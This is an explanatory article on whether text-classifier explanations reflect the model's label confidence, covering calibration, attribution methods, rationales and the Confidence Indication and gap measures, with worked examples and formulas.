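# Agreement between a model's confidence in its label and the confidence of its explanation

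## What are a model's confidence and an explanation's importance scores?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "supported" or "refuted" for a claim. Most classifiers also output a probability for the assigned label. A large neural network doesn't output reasons for its label, so researchers have built methods that explain individual predictions, usually by marking the words that most influenced the label.

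"Sure" and "confident" here mean only that the model gives its label a high probability. The probability and the explanation's importance scores can suggest different levels of confidence. For example, a model may label one review "positive" with probability 0.99 though no word in the explanation has a high score, and another with probability 0.51 though half its words do. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term Confidence Indication for the property that an explanation reflects the model's confidence in its label.

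### From raw scores to a probability

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per label. These numbers, the logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

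Suppose a tweet classifier produces the logits 2.0 for "positive", 0.5 for "neutral" and −1.0 for "negative". Softmax turns them into the probabilities 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The model predicts "positive", so its label confidence, the probability of the predicted label, is 0.786. Doubling all three logits would leave the ranking of the labels and the prediction unchanged but raise the label confidence to 0.950. A model can therefore predict labels well but give them probabilities that are too high or too low.

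Whether 0.95 is a bad probability depends on how often such predictions turn out right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the rate of success: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

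where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the label confidence.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 reviews. On 600 of them, its label confidence is about 0.95 and it gets 510 right (85%). On the other 400, its label confidence is about 0.70 and it gets 260 right (65%). The model is overconfident by 0.10 in the first group and by 0.05 in the second. Weighting each difference by the group's share of the reviews gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This is the expected calibration error, the main measure Guo and colleagues use.

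They found the same pattern in real networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a 5-layer network of a 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The training objective is a plausible reason. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing the probabilities of those correct labels towards 1, and a bigger network has more capacity to do so. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, tends to be overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

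Overconfidence is also not a fixed trait of neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers of that year were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that a still newer generation has too little confidence on data that resembles its training data. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Multiplying all the logits by a single fitted factor, much like the doubling above, cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016 without changing any label. Both studies cover only images, so whether a given text classifier is overconfident or underconfident still has to be measured.

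### Scores for a trained model, and rationales

An attribution method computes importance scores for an already trained model. An importance score is a number for how much a word, sentence or feature counts for a given label. Each score applies to only one label, so "superb" has one score for "positive" and another for "negative". A score below zero marks evidence against the label.

Atanasova and colleagues compared several attribution methods, which differ mainly in how they probe the model.

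Gradient methods measure how much the model's output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. A large change gives the word a high score.

Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a blank value and records how the output changes. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when "superb" is hidden, the word scores 0.30. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) points out that hiding inputs one at a time misses redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either would be enough for the label, hiding either one leaves the output unchanged, so both words score zero.

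Shapley value sampling accounts for near-synonyms in the input by averaging a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, including some without its near-synonym. The exact calculation requires every subset of the input, or 2ⁿ subsets for n words, so the method samples a fixed number of combinations at random.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. For text, LIME deletes many combinations of words from the input, collects the classifier's prediction for each altered version, and fits a linear model to those predictions. The linear model's weights are the importance scores.

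The other kind of explanation comes from a model that learns to produce it. A rationale is a selection of words or sentences from the input that serves as evidence for the label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven datasets in which human annotators marked this evidence, so a model can train on the marks as well as the labels. In one common design, a first component extracts the rationale and a second predicts the label from the extract alone. Other designs do both jobs on the full text. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022) gives a reading-comprehension example from a 2021 joint model, which keeps every sentence that it rates as evidence with a confidence of at least 0.5. This confidence is separate from label confidence, and a model can be certain which sentences matter but unsure which label they support.

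### Faithful explanations and agreeable ones

People can judge an explanation by whether it looks right to them or by whether it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first plausibility and the second faithfulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its label. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat it as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about it somewhere.

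Agreement with human rationales is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers count the overlap between the words that an explanation scores highly and the words that annotators marked. But the annotators marked the words *they* would rely on. A classifier may have learned to rely on something else, such as the name of a director whose films usually get good reviews, and a faithful explanation of that classifier would score badly. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness.

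They illustrate this with an invented system whose explanations highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would soon learn to distrust labels explained by punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

Tests of faithfulness change the model's input and measure the effect on its prediction. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the rationale is deleted. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.35, and the rationale influenced the prediction. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only the rationale, so a smaller value is better. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would be a good result.

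Not all researchers think every explanation needs such a test. DeYoung and colleagues regard a rationale as faithful by construction if the predicting component receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same checks as any other claim. Their caution seems right even for the extract-then-predict design, because the extracting component reads the full text. It could in effect choose the label itself and then pick words that signal that label to the predicting component.

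### Where Confidence Indication comes from

Each word has a score for every label. Atanasova and colleagues reason that when a model detects a pattern that strongly indicates one label, the words in the pattern should have high positive scores for that label and strongly negative scores for the rest. When the model has low confidence, it has presumably detected no strong sign of any label, so no word should score highly for any of them. In "a superb film", for example, "superb" might score +0.6 for "positive" and −0.6 for "negative", while in "the film runs for two hours", every word should score near zero for both. The spread between the labels' scores should therefore indicate the model's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues measure Confidence Indication as the error in predicting label confidence from that spread.

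The second half of this reasoning is an assumption, and they present it as one. A model's confidence can also be low because the input contains strong evidence for both labels. In "superb acting, dreadful script", two words may have large scores that pull in opposite directions, leaving the label confidence close to 0.5. The total of the scores is then small, so the intuition holds for the total but not for the largest individual score.

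Confidence Indication is one of five properties in the study, which applies them to three text-classification datasets and three types of neural network. Its four companions are these:

- Agreement with human rationales is the overlap between the importance scores and the words that annotators marked.
- Faithfulness is how fast the model's performance drops as one masks its words in order of importance, from none of them to all of them in steps of 10%.
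- Rationale Consistency is the extent to which two models with similar internal activations on an input also receive similar explanations for it.
- Dataset Consistency is the same comparison between two inputs to a single model.

The results support the warning about plausibility. The Transformer was the most accurate of the three model types, and its explanations agreed best with the human annotators. But the convolutional network, an older and simpler design, had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of the nine explanation methods.

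The question behind Confidence Indication is slightly older than its name. In 2018, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec included "certainty" in a published list of desirable properties of explanations. *Properties of Explanations*, a section of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes this property as whether the explanation reflects the certainty of the model, which is almost the same as the 2020 definition of Confidence Indication.

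Molnar's example, however, concerns a different kind of certainty from label confidence. Two patients each receive a 4% probability of cancer, and he asks whether the model is equally certain about both. Its label confidence is the same, since both patients get "no cancer" at 0.96. But the 4% may be less trustworthy for one of them, for instance if that patient is unlike anybody in the training data. Molnar would also welcome an explanation that states the model's certainty separately, whereas Atanasova and colleagues want to recover it from the importance scores. He gives no measure for this property. Atanasova and colleagues cite his 2018 list and discuss two of its other entries, but they never mention certainty. The question was therefore already in the 2018 list, while the link to the label's probability and the method for testing it date from 2020.

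### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its label confidence implies. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. The confidence gap is the difference, on one input, between label confidence (the model's own probability for the label) and explanation confidence (how strongly the explanation supports the label, on the chosen measure).

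Only calibration requires the true labels. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to a set of predictions, 80% of which are correct, and the scores in its explanations are as strong as 0.95 would warrant. The confidence gap is zero, but both confidences are too high. Robnik-Šikonja similarly separates the correctness of an explanation from the correctness of the prediction it explains, although he adds that in practice more accurate models have allowed better explanations.

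Faithfulness and the confidence gap are harder to distinguish, because both concern the explanation and the model. However, the masking test of faithfulness depends only on how the scores rank the words. If the scores for every input were rescaled so that the top word always got 1, the test would return the same result, even though a strong explanation and a weak one might now look alike. Conversely, if words were given random scores multiplied by the label confidence, the size of the scores would closely follow the model's confidence, but the explanation would still be useless for telling which words the model used.

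## How can the gap between them be defined and measured?

Label confidence is a single number, but an explanation is a list of scores or a selection of sentences, so researchers must first reduce the explanation to a number. They have done this in at least four ways, and the choice of method can change the size of the confidence gap and even its sign.

### Four meanings of explanation confidence

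Explanation confidence can mean the contrast between labels, or how much more the words count for the predicted label than for its rivals. Confidence Indication, as Atanasova and colleagues defined it in 2020, rests on this meaning. Let ω_{j,k} be the importance score of word j for the predicted label k. If there is only one other label, c, the contrast is

$$C = \sum_{j} \left(\omega_{j,k} - \omega_{j,c}\right)$$

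If "superb" scores +0.6 for "positive" and −0.6 for "negative", and no other word matters, the contrast is 1.2. The contrast isn't a probability, and its scale depends on the attribution method. Occlusion scores are changes in probability, while gradients are rates of change. Subtracting a contrast from a label confidence therefore gives a meaningless number.

Some models select their own evidence, and for them explanation confidence can be the probability with which the model selects a sentence. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, trained the joint model mentioned earlier, which reads a claim or question with a document, selects evidence sentences and predicts the label. For each sentence j it computes a number z_{j,k}, which is higher the more the sentence counts as evidence for label k. The sigmoid function turns the number for the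 predicted label into a probability:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_{j,k}}}$$

The sentence probabilities need not add up to 1, unlike softmax probabilities, so a document can have five sentences at 0.97 or none above 0.10. The explanation confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

A third possibility is the probability that the model gives to the same label when it sees only the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues subtract this from the original probability to get sufficiency:

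$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_k - m(r)_k$$

Here m(x)_k is the probability of label k for the full input, and m(r)_k is its probability for the rationale alone. If m(r)_k is taken as the explanation confidence, then sufficiency, m(x)_k − m(r)_k, is the confidence gap. The two values can be subtracted meaningfully because both are probabilities of the same label from the same model. A negative value means that the model is more confident in its label when it sees only the rationale. For example, on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, rationales from LIME had an average sufficiency of −0.079.

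An attribution method scores words but doesn't select a rationale, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many of the top words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. Because any single cut-off is arbitrary, they also average the result over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%. They report the same figure for randomly chosen words as a comparison. On film reviews, the probability fell by 0.093 on average when the classifier saw only LIME's words and by 0.330 when it saw only random ones. On a dataset of medical trial reports, where the classifier was poor, random words gave −0.026, so a value near zero there doesn't show that the explanation is good. A more basic concern is how models respond to fragments. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident after losing most of their input, even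 though the few remaining words looked like nonsense to people.

In their 2021 paper, Atanasova and colleagues also use the word sufficiency, but define it as the share of inputs on which the model keeps its label when it sees only the selected sentences. Under this definition, a fall in label confidence from 0.98 to 0.51 would count as a success, so this score can't measure a confidence gap.

Finally, explanation confidence can mean stability, or how little the scores change when someone computes the explanation again for the same model and input. They can change because many attribution methods draw random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, study this for SHAP, a widely used family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Their versions fill in missing features from a random sample of 100 other rows of the data. For two runs with scores φ and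 φ′, they compute the ordinary distance between the two lists and the overlap between the two sets of top features, A and B:

$$D_{\ell_2} = \sqrt{\sum_m (\phi_m - \phi'_m)^2} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{Jac}} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two runs share two of their top three features, the sets contain four different features in total and the second distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. In the paper's opening example, a model rejects a loan application. One run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The paper also uses a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and calculates the average change in each feature's score to identify the features responsible for the instability.

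Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, get at the same thing from a single run. Their version of LIME puts a credible interval around each score, a range that contains the score with, say, 95% probability. They approximate the variance of a score as

$$\text{Var}(\phi_i) \approx \frac{4 s^2}{\bar{\pi} N}$$

where N is the number of altered inputs, s² measures how badly the linear model fits the classifier's predictions on them, and π̄ is their average closeness to the original input. Four times as many altered inputs make the interval half as wide, and with enough of them it shrinks to nothing, whatever the label confidence. For one person in COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, the intervals overlapped so much after 100 altered inputs that no feature was clearly the most important. After 2,000, one was. The classifier and its prediction were the same throughout.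 The interval mostly reflects how much computing went into the explanation, plus how well a straight line can imitate the classifier near that input.

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), a guide for classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, uses "explanation confidence" to mean roughly the confidence of the method that generates the explanation, and recommends reporting it separately from the classifier's own confidence. The advice is sensible, but the term could also mean how strongly the explanation supports the label. A method can have very high confidence that a word's score is 0.02, even though a score that low is weak support for the label.

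### One redundant review and one conflicting review

Two invented film reviews show how much these meanings can differ. The classifier has two labels and assigns each a confidence of 0.50 when it detects no opinion.

The redundant review is "The acting is superb. The script is brilliant. It runs for two hours." The model labels it "positive" with probability 0.95, and either sentence of praise alone would be enough for that. The conflicting review is "The acting is superb. The script is dreadful. It runs for two hours." The model labels it "positive" with probability only 0.55. Removing the sentence about the script would raise that probability to 0.95, and removing the sentence about the acting would lower it to 0.10.

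| | Redundant review | Conflicting review |
|---|---|---|
| Label confidence | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Contrast of occlusion scores | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Selection probability of the top sentence | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Probability from "The acting is superb" alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that two runs agree on the top sentence | 50% | 100% |

Hiding whole sentences instead of words gives every sentence in the redundant review a score of zero, because occlusion misses redundancy. In the conflicting review, the sentence about the acting scores 0.55 − 0.10 = +0.45 for "positive" and the one about the script scores 0.55 − 0.95 = −0.40. The scores for "negative" are the same with the signs reversed, so the contrast is 2 × (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.10. The explanation of the uncertain prediction therefore has the higher contrast.

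The selection probabilities are invented but plausible, because each review contains a sentence that is obviously evidence for "positive", and a model can identify it whatever else the review contains. The selection probability matches the label confidence for the redundant review and exceeds it by 0.42 for the conflicting review.

The probability from the rationale alone depends on which sentences the rationale includes. With "The acting is superb" as the only evidence, sufficiency is 0 for the redundant review and 0.55 − 0.95 = −0.40 for the conflicting one. If the conflicting review's rationale also included the sentence about the script, the probability would fall to 0.55 and the gap would be 0.

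For the last row, suppose that each run of Shapley value sampling adds the sentences in one random order and credits each with the resulting change in probability. In the redundant review, whichever sentence of praise comes first gets the full 0.45 and the other gets nothing, so two runs agree half the time. In the conflicting review, the acting gets +0.45 and the script −0.40 in either order. Stability is therefore perfect for the low-confidence prediction but poor for the high-confidence one.

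Real implementations average over many orders. The two sentences of praise would then each score close to 0.225, and the distance between two runs would become small. But because the two scores would still be nearly tied, chance would still determine which ranked higher. Hwang and colleagues also found in real data that the top features could change even when the distance between the scores was small.

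The contrast also depends on the attribution method. Computed from these Shapley scores, it is 2 × 0.45 = 0.90 for the redundant review and 0.10 for the conflicting one, so it follows label confidence closely. Two researchers measuring the contrast on the same classifier could reach opposite conclusions about the redundant review if they used different attribution methods.

Both kinds of input are plausible. When the 2021 model was given only the sentences it had selected, it kept its label on 85.1% of the inputs from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. It kept its label on the same percentage when given only the sentences it had not selected. Atanasova and colleagues note that a FEVER document often contains several sentences that would each settle the claim, though they also suspect that the model partly bases its label on the wording of the claim. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*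 (2025) reports stable explanations of uncertain predictions. These were counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the label, and they tended to be more stable where the data left more doubt about the right label.

### The 2020 measure, step by step

Atanasova and colleagues turned the contrast into a test of how well an attribution method's scores predict label confidence.

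The first step is the Saliency Distance (SD), which compares the scores for the predicted label k with those for all other labels, written K∖k, and adds up the result over the words:

$$SD = \sum_{j} D\left(\omega_{j,k},\ \omega_{j,K \setminus k}\right)$$

With two labels, D is a subtraction and the Saliency Distance is the contrast C from above. With more labels, each word has one difference for each rival label, and D keeps the largest, the smallest and the average of them, so the Saliency Distance consists of three numbers.

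For example, a model might label the tweet "great news" as "positive" rather than "neutral" or "negative". If "great" scores 0.50, −0.20 and −0.30 for those labels in that order, its score for "positive" is 0.70 higher than for "neutral" and 0.80 higher than for "negative". The largest, smallest and average of these differences are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. If "news" scores 0.05, 0.00 and 0.02, its differences are 0.05 and 0.03, so its three values are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04. Adding the two words' values gives the tweet a Saliency Distance of (0.85, 0.73, 0.79).

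With exactly three labels, there are only two differences, so their average is always the midpoint between the larger and the smaller and adds no information. This applies to two of the study's three datasets, the tweets and e-SNLI. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Summing over the words lets opposite scores cancel out, as they should in the conflicting review. But because the sum isn't divided by the length of the text, many weak scores can add up to as much as one strong score. Length varies a lot in the study, where film reviews average 835 words or word pieces and tweets about 20.

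The next step converts the Saliency Distance into a predicted label confidence by logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve so that the result lies between 0 and 1. With two labels, the curve has the form

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \cdot SD)}}$$

and the regression chooses a and b to fit a set of training inputs. Suppose it arrives at a = 0.2 and b = 3. With the Shapley scores, the redundant review has a Saliency Distance of 0.90 and the conflicting one 0.10, and the curve predicts confidences of 0.95 and 0.62. The true values are 0.95 and 0.55, so the errors are 0.00 and 0.07.

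The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of these errors over N inputs:

$$MAE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| p_{i,k} - \hat{p}_i \right|$$

The MAE is easy to interpret. In the invented example it is about 0.04, which means that the prediction misses the label confidence by about 0.04 on average. Lower is better. The formula in the paper leaves out the division by N, but values such as 0.087 for a dataset of thousands of inputs can only be averages.

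Atanasova and colleagues split the data into training and test parts in five different ways. They fit the regression on each training part and average the error over the five test parts, so each error comes from inputs not used in that fit. They repeat this for classifiers that differ only in their training seed, and report the mean and standard deviation.

They also report the largest single error, because a low average can hide a few very bad predictions. When they replaced the importance scores with random numbers on e-SNLI, the average error was 0.087 but the largest was 0.527. A user who relied on such an explanation would be badly misled on a few inputs, probably those where the model was least sure.

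### The direct gap of 2021

The 2021 model needs no regression for a comparison, because its sentence scores are already probabilities. Atanasova and colleagues take the selection probability of the top sentence and compare it with the label confidence:

$$\text{gap}_i = \left| p_{i,k} - \max_j s_{i,j} \right|$$

If the model labels a claim "refuted" with 0.98 confidence and gives its best sentence a score of 0.90, the gap is 0.08. The gap averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 on the paper's three datasets when training did not target it.

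The direct gap is the most literal measure of whether the explanation and label convey the same confidence. A reader who sees "0.90" next to a sentence can use it without knowing any fitted curve. But one probability is about whether a sentence is evidence, and the other is about which label is right, so the gap can be large even when the model has made no mistake. In the conflicting review, the gap is 0.42, although "The acting is superb" is evidence for "positive" and 0.55 is a sensible confidence for a mixed review.

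The measure also uses only the best sentence, so a document with one strong sentence and a document with ten get the same explanation confidence. The two numbers aren't independent either, because the model multiplies a preliminary label prediction by the sentence scores to get its final label prediction, so some agreement may come from the model's design.

### The base-rate problem

A small error can mean that the explanations carry a lot of information about label confidence, or that label confidence barely varies. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, nine with a label confidence of 0.98 and one with 0.55. Someone who guesses 0.98 every time, without reading the explanations, is right nine times and off by 0.43 once. The MAE is 0.43 / 10 = 0.043.

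Suppose instead that five predictions have a confidence of 0.98 and five have 0.55. The same guess is off by 0.43 for half of the predictions, so the MAE is 0.215. No other fixed guess would do better, since any number between 0.55 and 0.98 also gives 0.215. An attribution method with an MAE of 0.05 would be excellent here, even though it would be worse than no explanation in the first case.

Some of Atanasova and colleagues' classifiers, such as the Transformer, had such consistently high label confidence that the regression began to predict only the average confidence. In the example with nine high values and one low one, the average is 0.937, and predicting it every time gives an MAE of 0.077. The regression could reach that MAE even with random scores.

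To fix this, they up-sample the inputs with low confidence. They divide the label confidences into ten intervals, from 0.0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0, and count the regression's training inputs in each. They then repeat randomly chosen inputs from the emptier intervals until each holds as many as the fullest. In the example, the prediction with 0.55 would appear nine times instead of once. A regression that found nothing useful in the explanations would now predict 0.765, the average of the balanced set, for every input. It would be off by 0.215 each time, including on the original ten inputs, so it could no longer achieve a low error by ignoring the explanation.

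Up-sampling has a large effect on the real data. On e-SNLI, random scores have an MAE of 0.087 without up-sampling and 0.276 with it, while the Transformer's scores from Shapley value sampling have an MAE of 0.071 and 0.158. The advantage over random scores therefore grows from 0.016 to 0.118. Up-sampling can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. Shapley value sampling seems to reveal the Transformer's confidence better than the convolutional network's without up-sampling (0.071 against 0.103), but worse with it (0.158 against 0.133).

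These comparisons need a baseline from the same classifier, but the published table has only one row for random scores, above the results for all three types of classifier. On e-SNLI without up-sampling, every attribution method has a higher error for the convolutional network (0.103 to 0.140) than the error in that row. The random row probably comes from the Transformer, whose confidences vary less and are therefore easier to guess, since real scores are unlikely to be consistently worse than random ones.

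Up-sampling also has weaknesses. It only repeats inputs, so if an interval contains just three, the regression may fit the peculiarities of those three. It cannot fill an empty interval, and some intervals must be empty because the predicted label always has a probability of at least one third when there are three labels, and at least one half when there are two. The balanced error also differs from the error a user would meet, because most of a user's inputs would have high label confidence. Atanasova and colleagues report both versions, and the ordinary MAE is hard to interpret without the balanced one.

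The direct gap has the same base-rate problem, and the 2021 paper offers no remedy for it. If the model gave its top sentence 0.98 on every input, the average gap over the first ten predictions would again be 0.043, though the sentence scores would carry no information about confidence. Something like this could happen in practice, because training on human rationales pushes the scores of evidence sentences towards 1, just as training on labels pushes label confidence towards 1. The paper compares the model only with a version of itself that has an extra training objective. A third row, with the best constant score in place of the real ones, would have been easy to add.

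### Predictable is not the same as equal

The 2020 measure tests whether label confidence can be predicted from the scores, while the 2021 measure tests whether two numbers are equal, so scores can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose three predictions have label confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and an attribution method gives them Saliency Distances of 0.020, 0.074 and 0.100. The distances rise as confidence falls. Gradients can behave like this because a probability already close to 1 barely changes when a word changes. A logistic regression with a = 3.63 and b = −34.3 still recovers all three confidences almost exactly, so the MAE is close to zero. The attribution method would therefore score very well on Confidence Indication, even though a reader who took larger distances as a sign of higher confidence would rank the predictions in reverse order.

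The size of the scores can mislead a reader even when their order is right. If a method's scores run from 0.001 to 0.01, the regression compensates with a larger b, but a reader has no fitted curve for interpreting the scores. Fitting one takes many predictions from the same classifier, with their label confidences, and anyone who has those can look up the label confidence directly. Displays also often remove the information about size. The opening example in the 2020 paper shows the scores of several attribution methods for one tweet, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A heat map drawn this way can look equally vivid for predictions at 0.51 and 0.99, even if the original scores were very different.

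*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a prediction the model is highly uncertain about may give users a false sense of confidence. Methods such as LIME explain the predicted probability without taking the model's uncertainty into account. A low MAE would not prevent this problem, because it measures what a regression can extract from the explanation, not what a person sees in it.

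The two confidences can also be nearly equal on average without one predicting the other, as the constant score of 0.98 shows. With that score, the explanation looks the same for confident and uncertain predictions, although readers most need to see a difference when a prediction is uncertain.

The 2021 paper uses predictability as the training objective and equality as the evaluation measure. During training, a small fitted layer predicts the label confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores. The evaluation measures the gap between the label confidence and the top sentence's score. Improving one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the other.

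### Choosing a measure, and adding a rank correlation

The 2020 measure is better for comparing attribution methods whose scores have different scales, because the regression accounts for scale. It should be used with up-sampling and with random scores for the same classifier. The direct gap suits explanations that show people a probability, provided that a constant score serves as the baseline. Sufficiency suits checking whether a rationale would be enough evidence on its own. Stability is worth checking first, because it indicates whether the scores can be trusted at all, but the two reviews show why it's a poor substitute for the model's confidence.

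None of these measures shows whether explanation confidence rises and falls with label confidence. A rank correlation would. Spearman's ρ replaces the values in each list with their ranks, and if there are no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of predictions and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of prediction i. It runs from +1, for the same order in both lists, to −1, for the opposite order. The three predictions with the reversed scores have rank differences of 2, 0 and 2, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. The sign reveals at once the problem that a near-zero MAE conceals. A constant score has no ranking, so it can't earn a good correlation however small its average gap.

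Atanasova and colleagues use Spearman's ρ for two other properties, Rationale Consistency and Dataset Consistency. They prefer it to Pearson correlation because they expect differences in explanations and differences in activations to increase together, but not in proportion. The same argument applies to label confidence and importance scores, yet for Confidence Indication they report only the average and maximum errors.

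A rank correlation can't replace those errors because it doesn't test whether the scores are equal. If one set of scores is a hundredth of the other, the correlation is still +1. It also gives the difference between 0.981 and 0.983 as much weight as any other difference in rank, and when a classifier's confidence is nearly always high, most of the ranking consists of such small differences. Up-sampling wouldn't fix this, but computing ρ separately for the less confident predictions might help.

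The confidence gap concerns one input at a time, so a rank correlation that measures it has to be computed over individual predictions. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a perfect ρ of −1.0 between a model's uncertainty and the stability of its explanations on pictures of plant leaves, but this correlation is between averages. At each level of added noise, the study takes the mean uncertainty and the mean similarity between the explanations of the clean and noisy pictures. The correlation is perfect if one average rises every time the other falls, so at any single noise level, the pictures with the most uncertain predictions could still have the most stable explanations.

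## Which explanation methods carry the model's confidence, and why?

Some attribution methods produce scores that add up to the model's output, so a reader can work out the label confidence from the total and a starting value. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes near the input, and that slope often shrinks as confidence rises. This difference explains much of what Atanasova and colleagues found in 2020, including one result that they did not explain.

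### Scores that add up to the output

With two labels, the arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If a model assigns probability p to the label "positive", the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the sigmoid function converts them back to p. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50.

An attribution method has the completeness property if the scores φ for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output f for x and its output for a baseline x′, usually a blank text:

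$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

Suppose a classifier gives a blank text log-odds of −0.2 for "positive". In a short review, "superb" scores 1.5, "moving" 0.9 and "overlong" −0.3, and the other words score zero. The log-odds for the review are −0.2 + 1.5 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.9, which is a probability of 0.87. If every word's score were half as large, the log-odds would be 0.85 and the probability 0.70. If every word's score were a tenth as large, the probability would be 0.50.

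A heat map can hide the model's confidence, because many displays rescale the scores so that the strongest word always has the value 1. Dividing the original scores by 1.5 and the halved scores by 0.75 gives 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2 in both cases. The two heat maps are therefore identical, although one belongs to a prediction at 0.87 and the other to a prediction at 0.70. Rescaling preserves the ratios between words but removes the total, which carries the confidence. A fixed colour scale for all inputs would preserve the confidence, provided the display also gave the baseline.

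Shapley values are complete because each one averages a word's steps along paths from the blank text to the full text. In the example, the log-odds start at −0.2, rise to 1.3 with "superb" and to 2.2 with "moving", and fall to 1.9 with "overlong". Adding the words in another order might produce steps of other sizes, but they would still add up to 2.1 because the start and the end stay the same. The averages over many orders therefore also add up to 2.1. A small random sample of orders makes the individual scores noisy but still gives the exact total, as long as each order runs to the end.

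Integrated gradients, another attribution method, reach the same total by a different route. The method moves the numbers that represent the text gradually from x′ to x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Adding this up over all i gives the total change of f along the path, which is f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

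LIME is only approximately complete. Its linear model estimates the classifier's output as an intercept plus the weights of the words present, so the intercept and all the weights should sum to roughly the output for the full text. How close the sum comes depends on how well the linear model fits. The intercept acts as the baseline, but it varies from input to input and is not included in the scores.

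Occlusion has no such property. In the redundant review from the previous section, every sentence scored zero although the label confidence was 0.95.

### From the total to the label confidence

The 2020 measure predicts label confidence from the Saliency Distance, the contrast between the scores for the predicted label and those for its rivals. With two labels and scores in log-odds, the scores for "negative" are the scores for "positive" with the signs reversed, so the example's Saliency Distance is 2 × 2.1 = 4.2. A logistic regression with a = −0.2 and b = 0.5 then returns sigmoid(−0.2 + 0.5 × 4.2) = sigmoid(1.9) ≈ 0.87. A complete method should therefore do very well on Confidence Indication, partly because of this arithmetic.

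The baseline can interfere with this. Log-odds of −0.2 for "positive" are +0.2 for "negative", but the regression uses the same a for both predictions. At −0.2 the effect is small, since a total of 2.1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.87 for a "positive" prediction and 0.91 for a "negative" one. But a network may well assign a confident label to a blank text. If a blank text had log-odds of 1.5 for "positive", a total of 2.0 would correspond to a confidence of 0.97 for a "positive" prediction and 0.62 for a "negative" one, and the regression would have to predict the same value for both.

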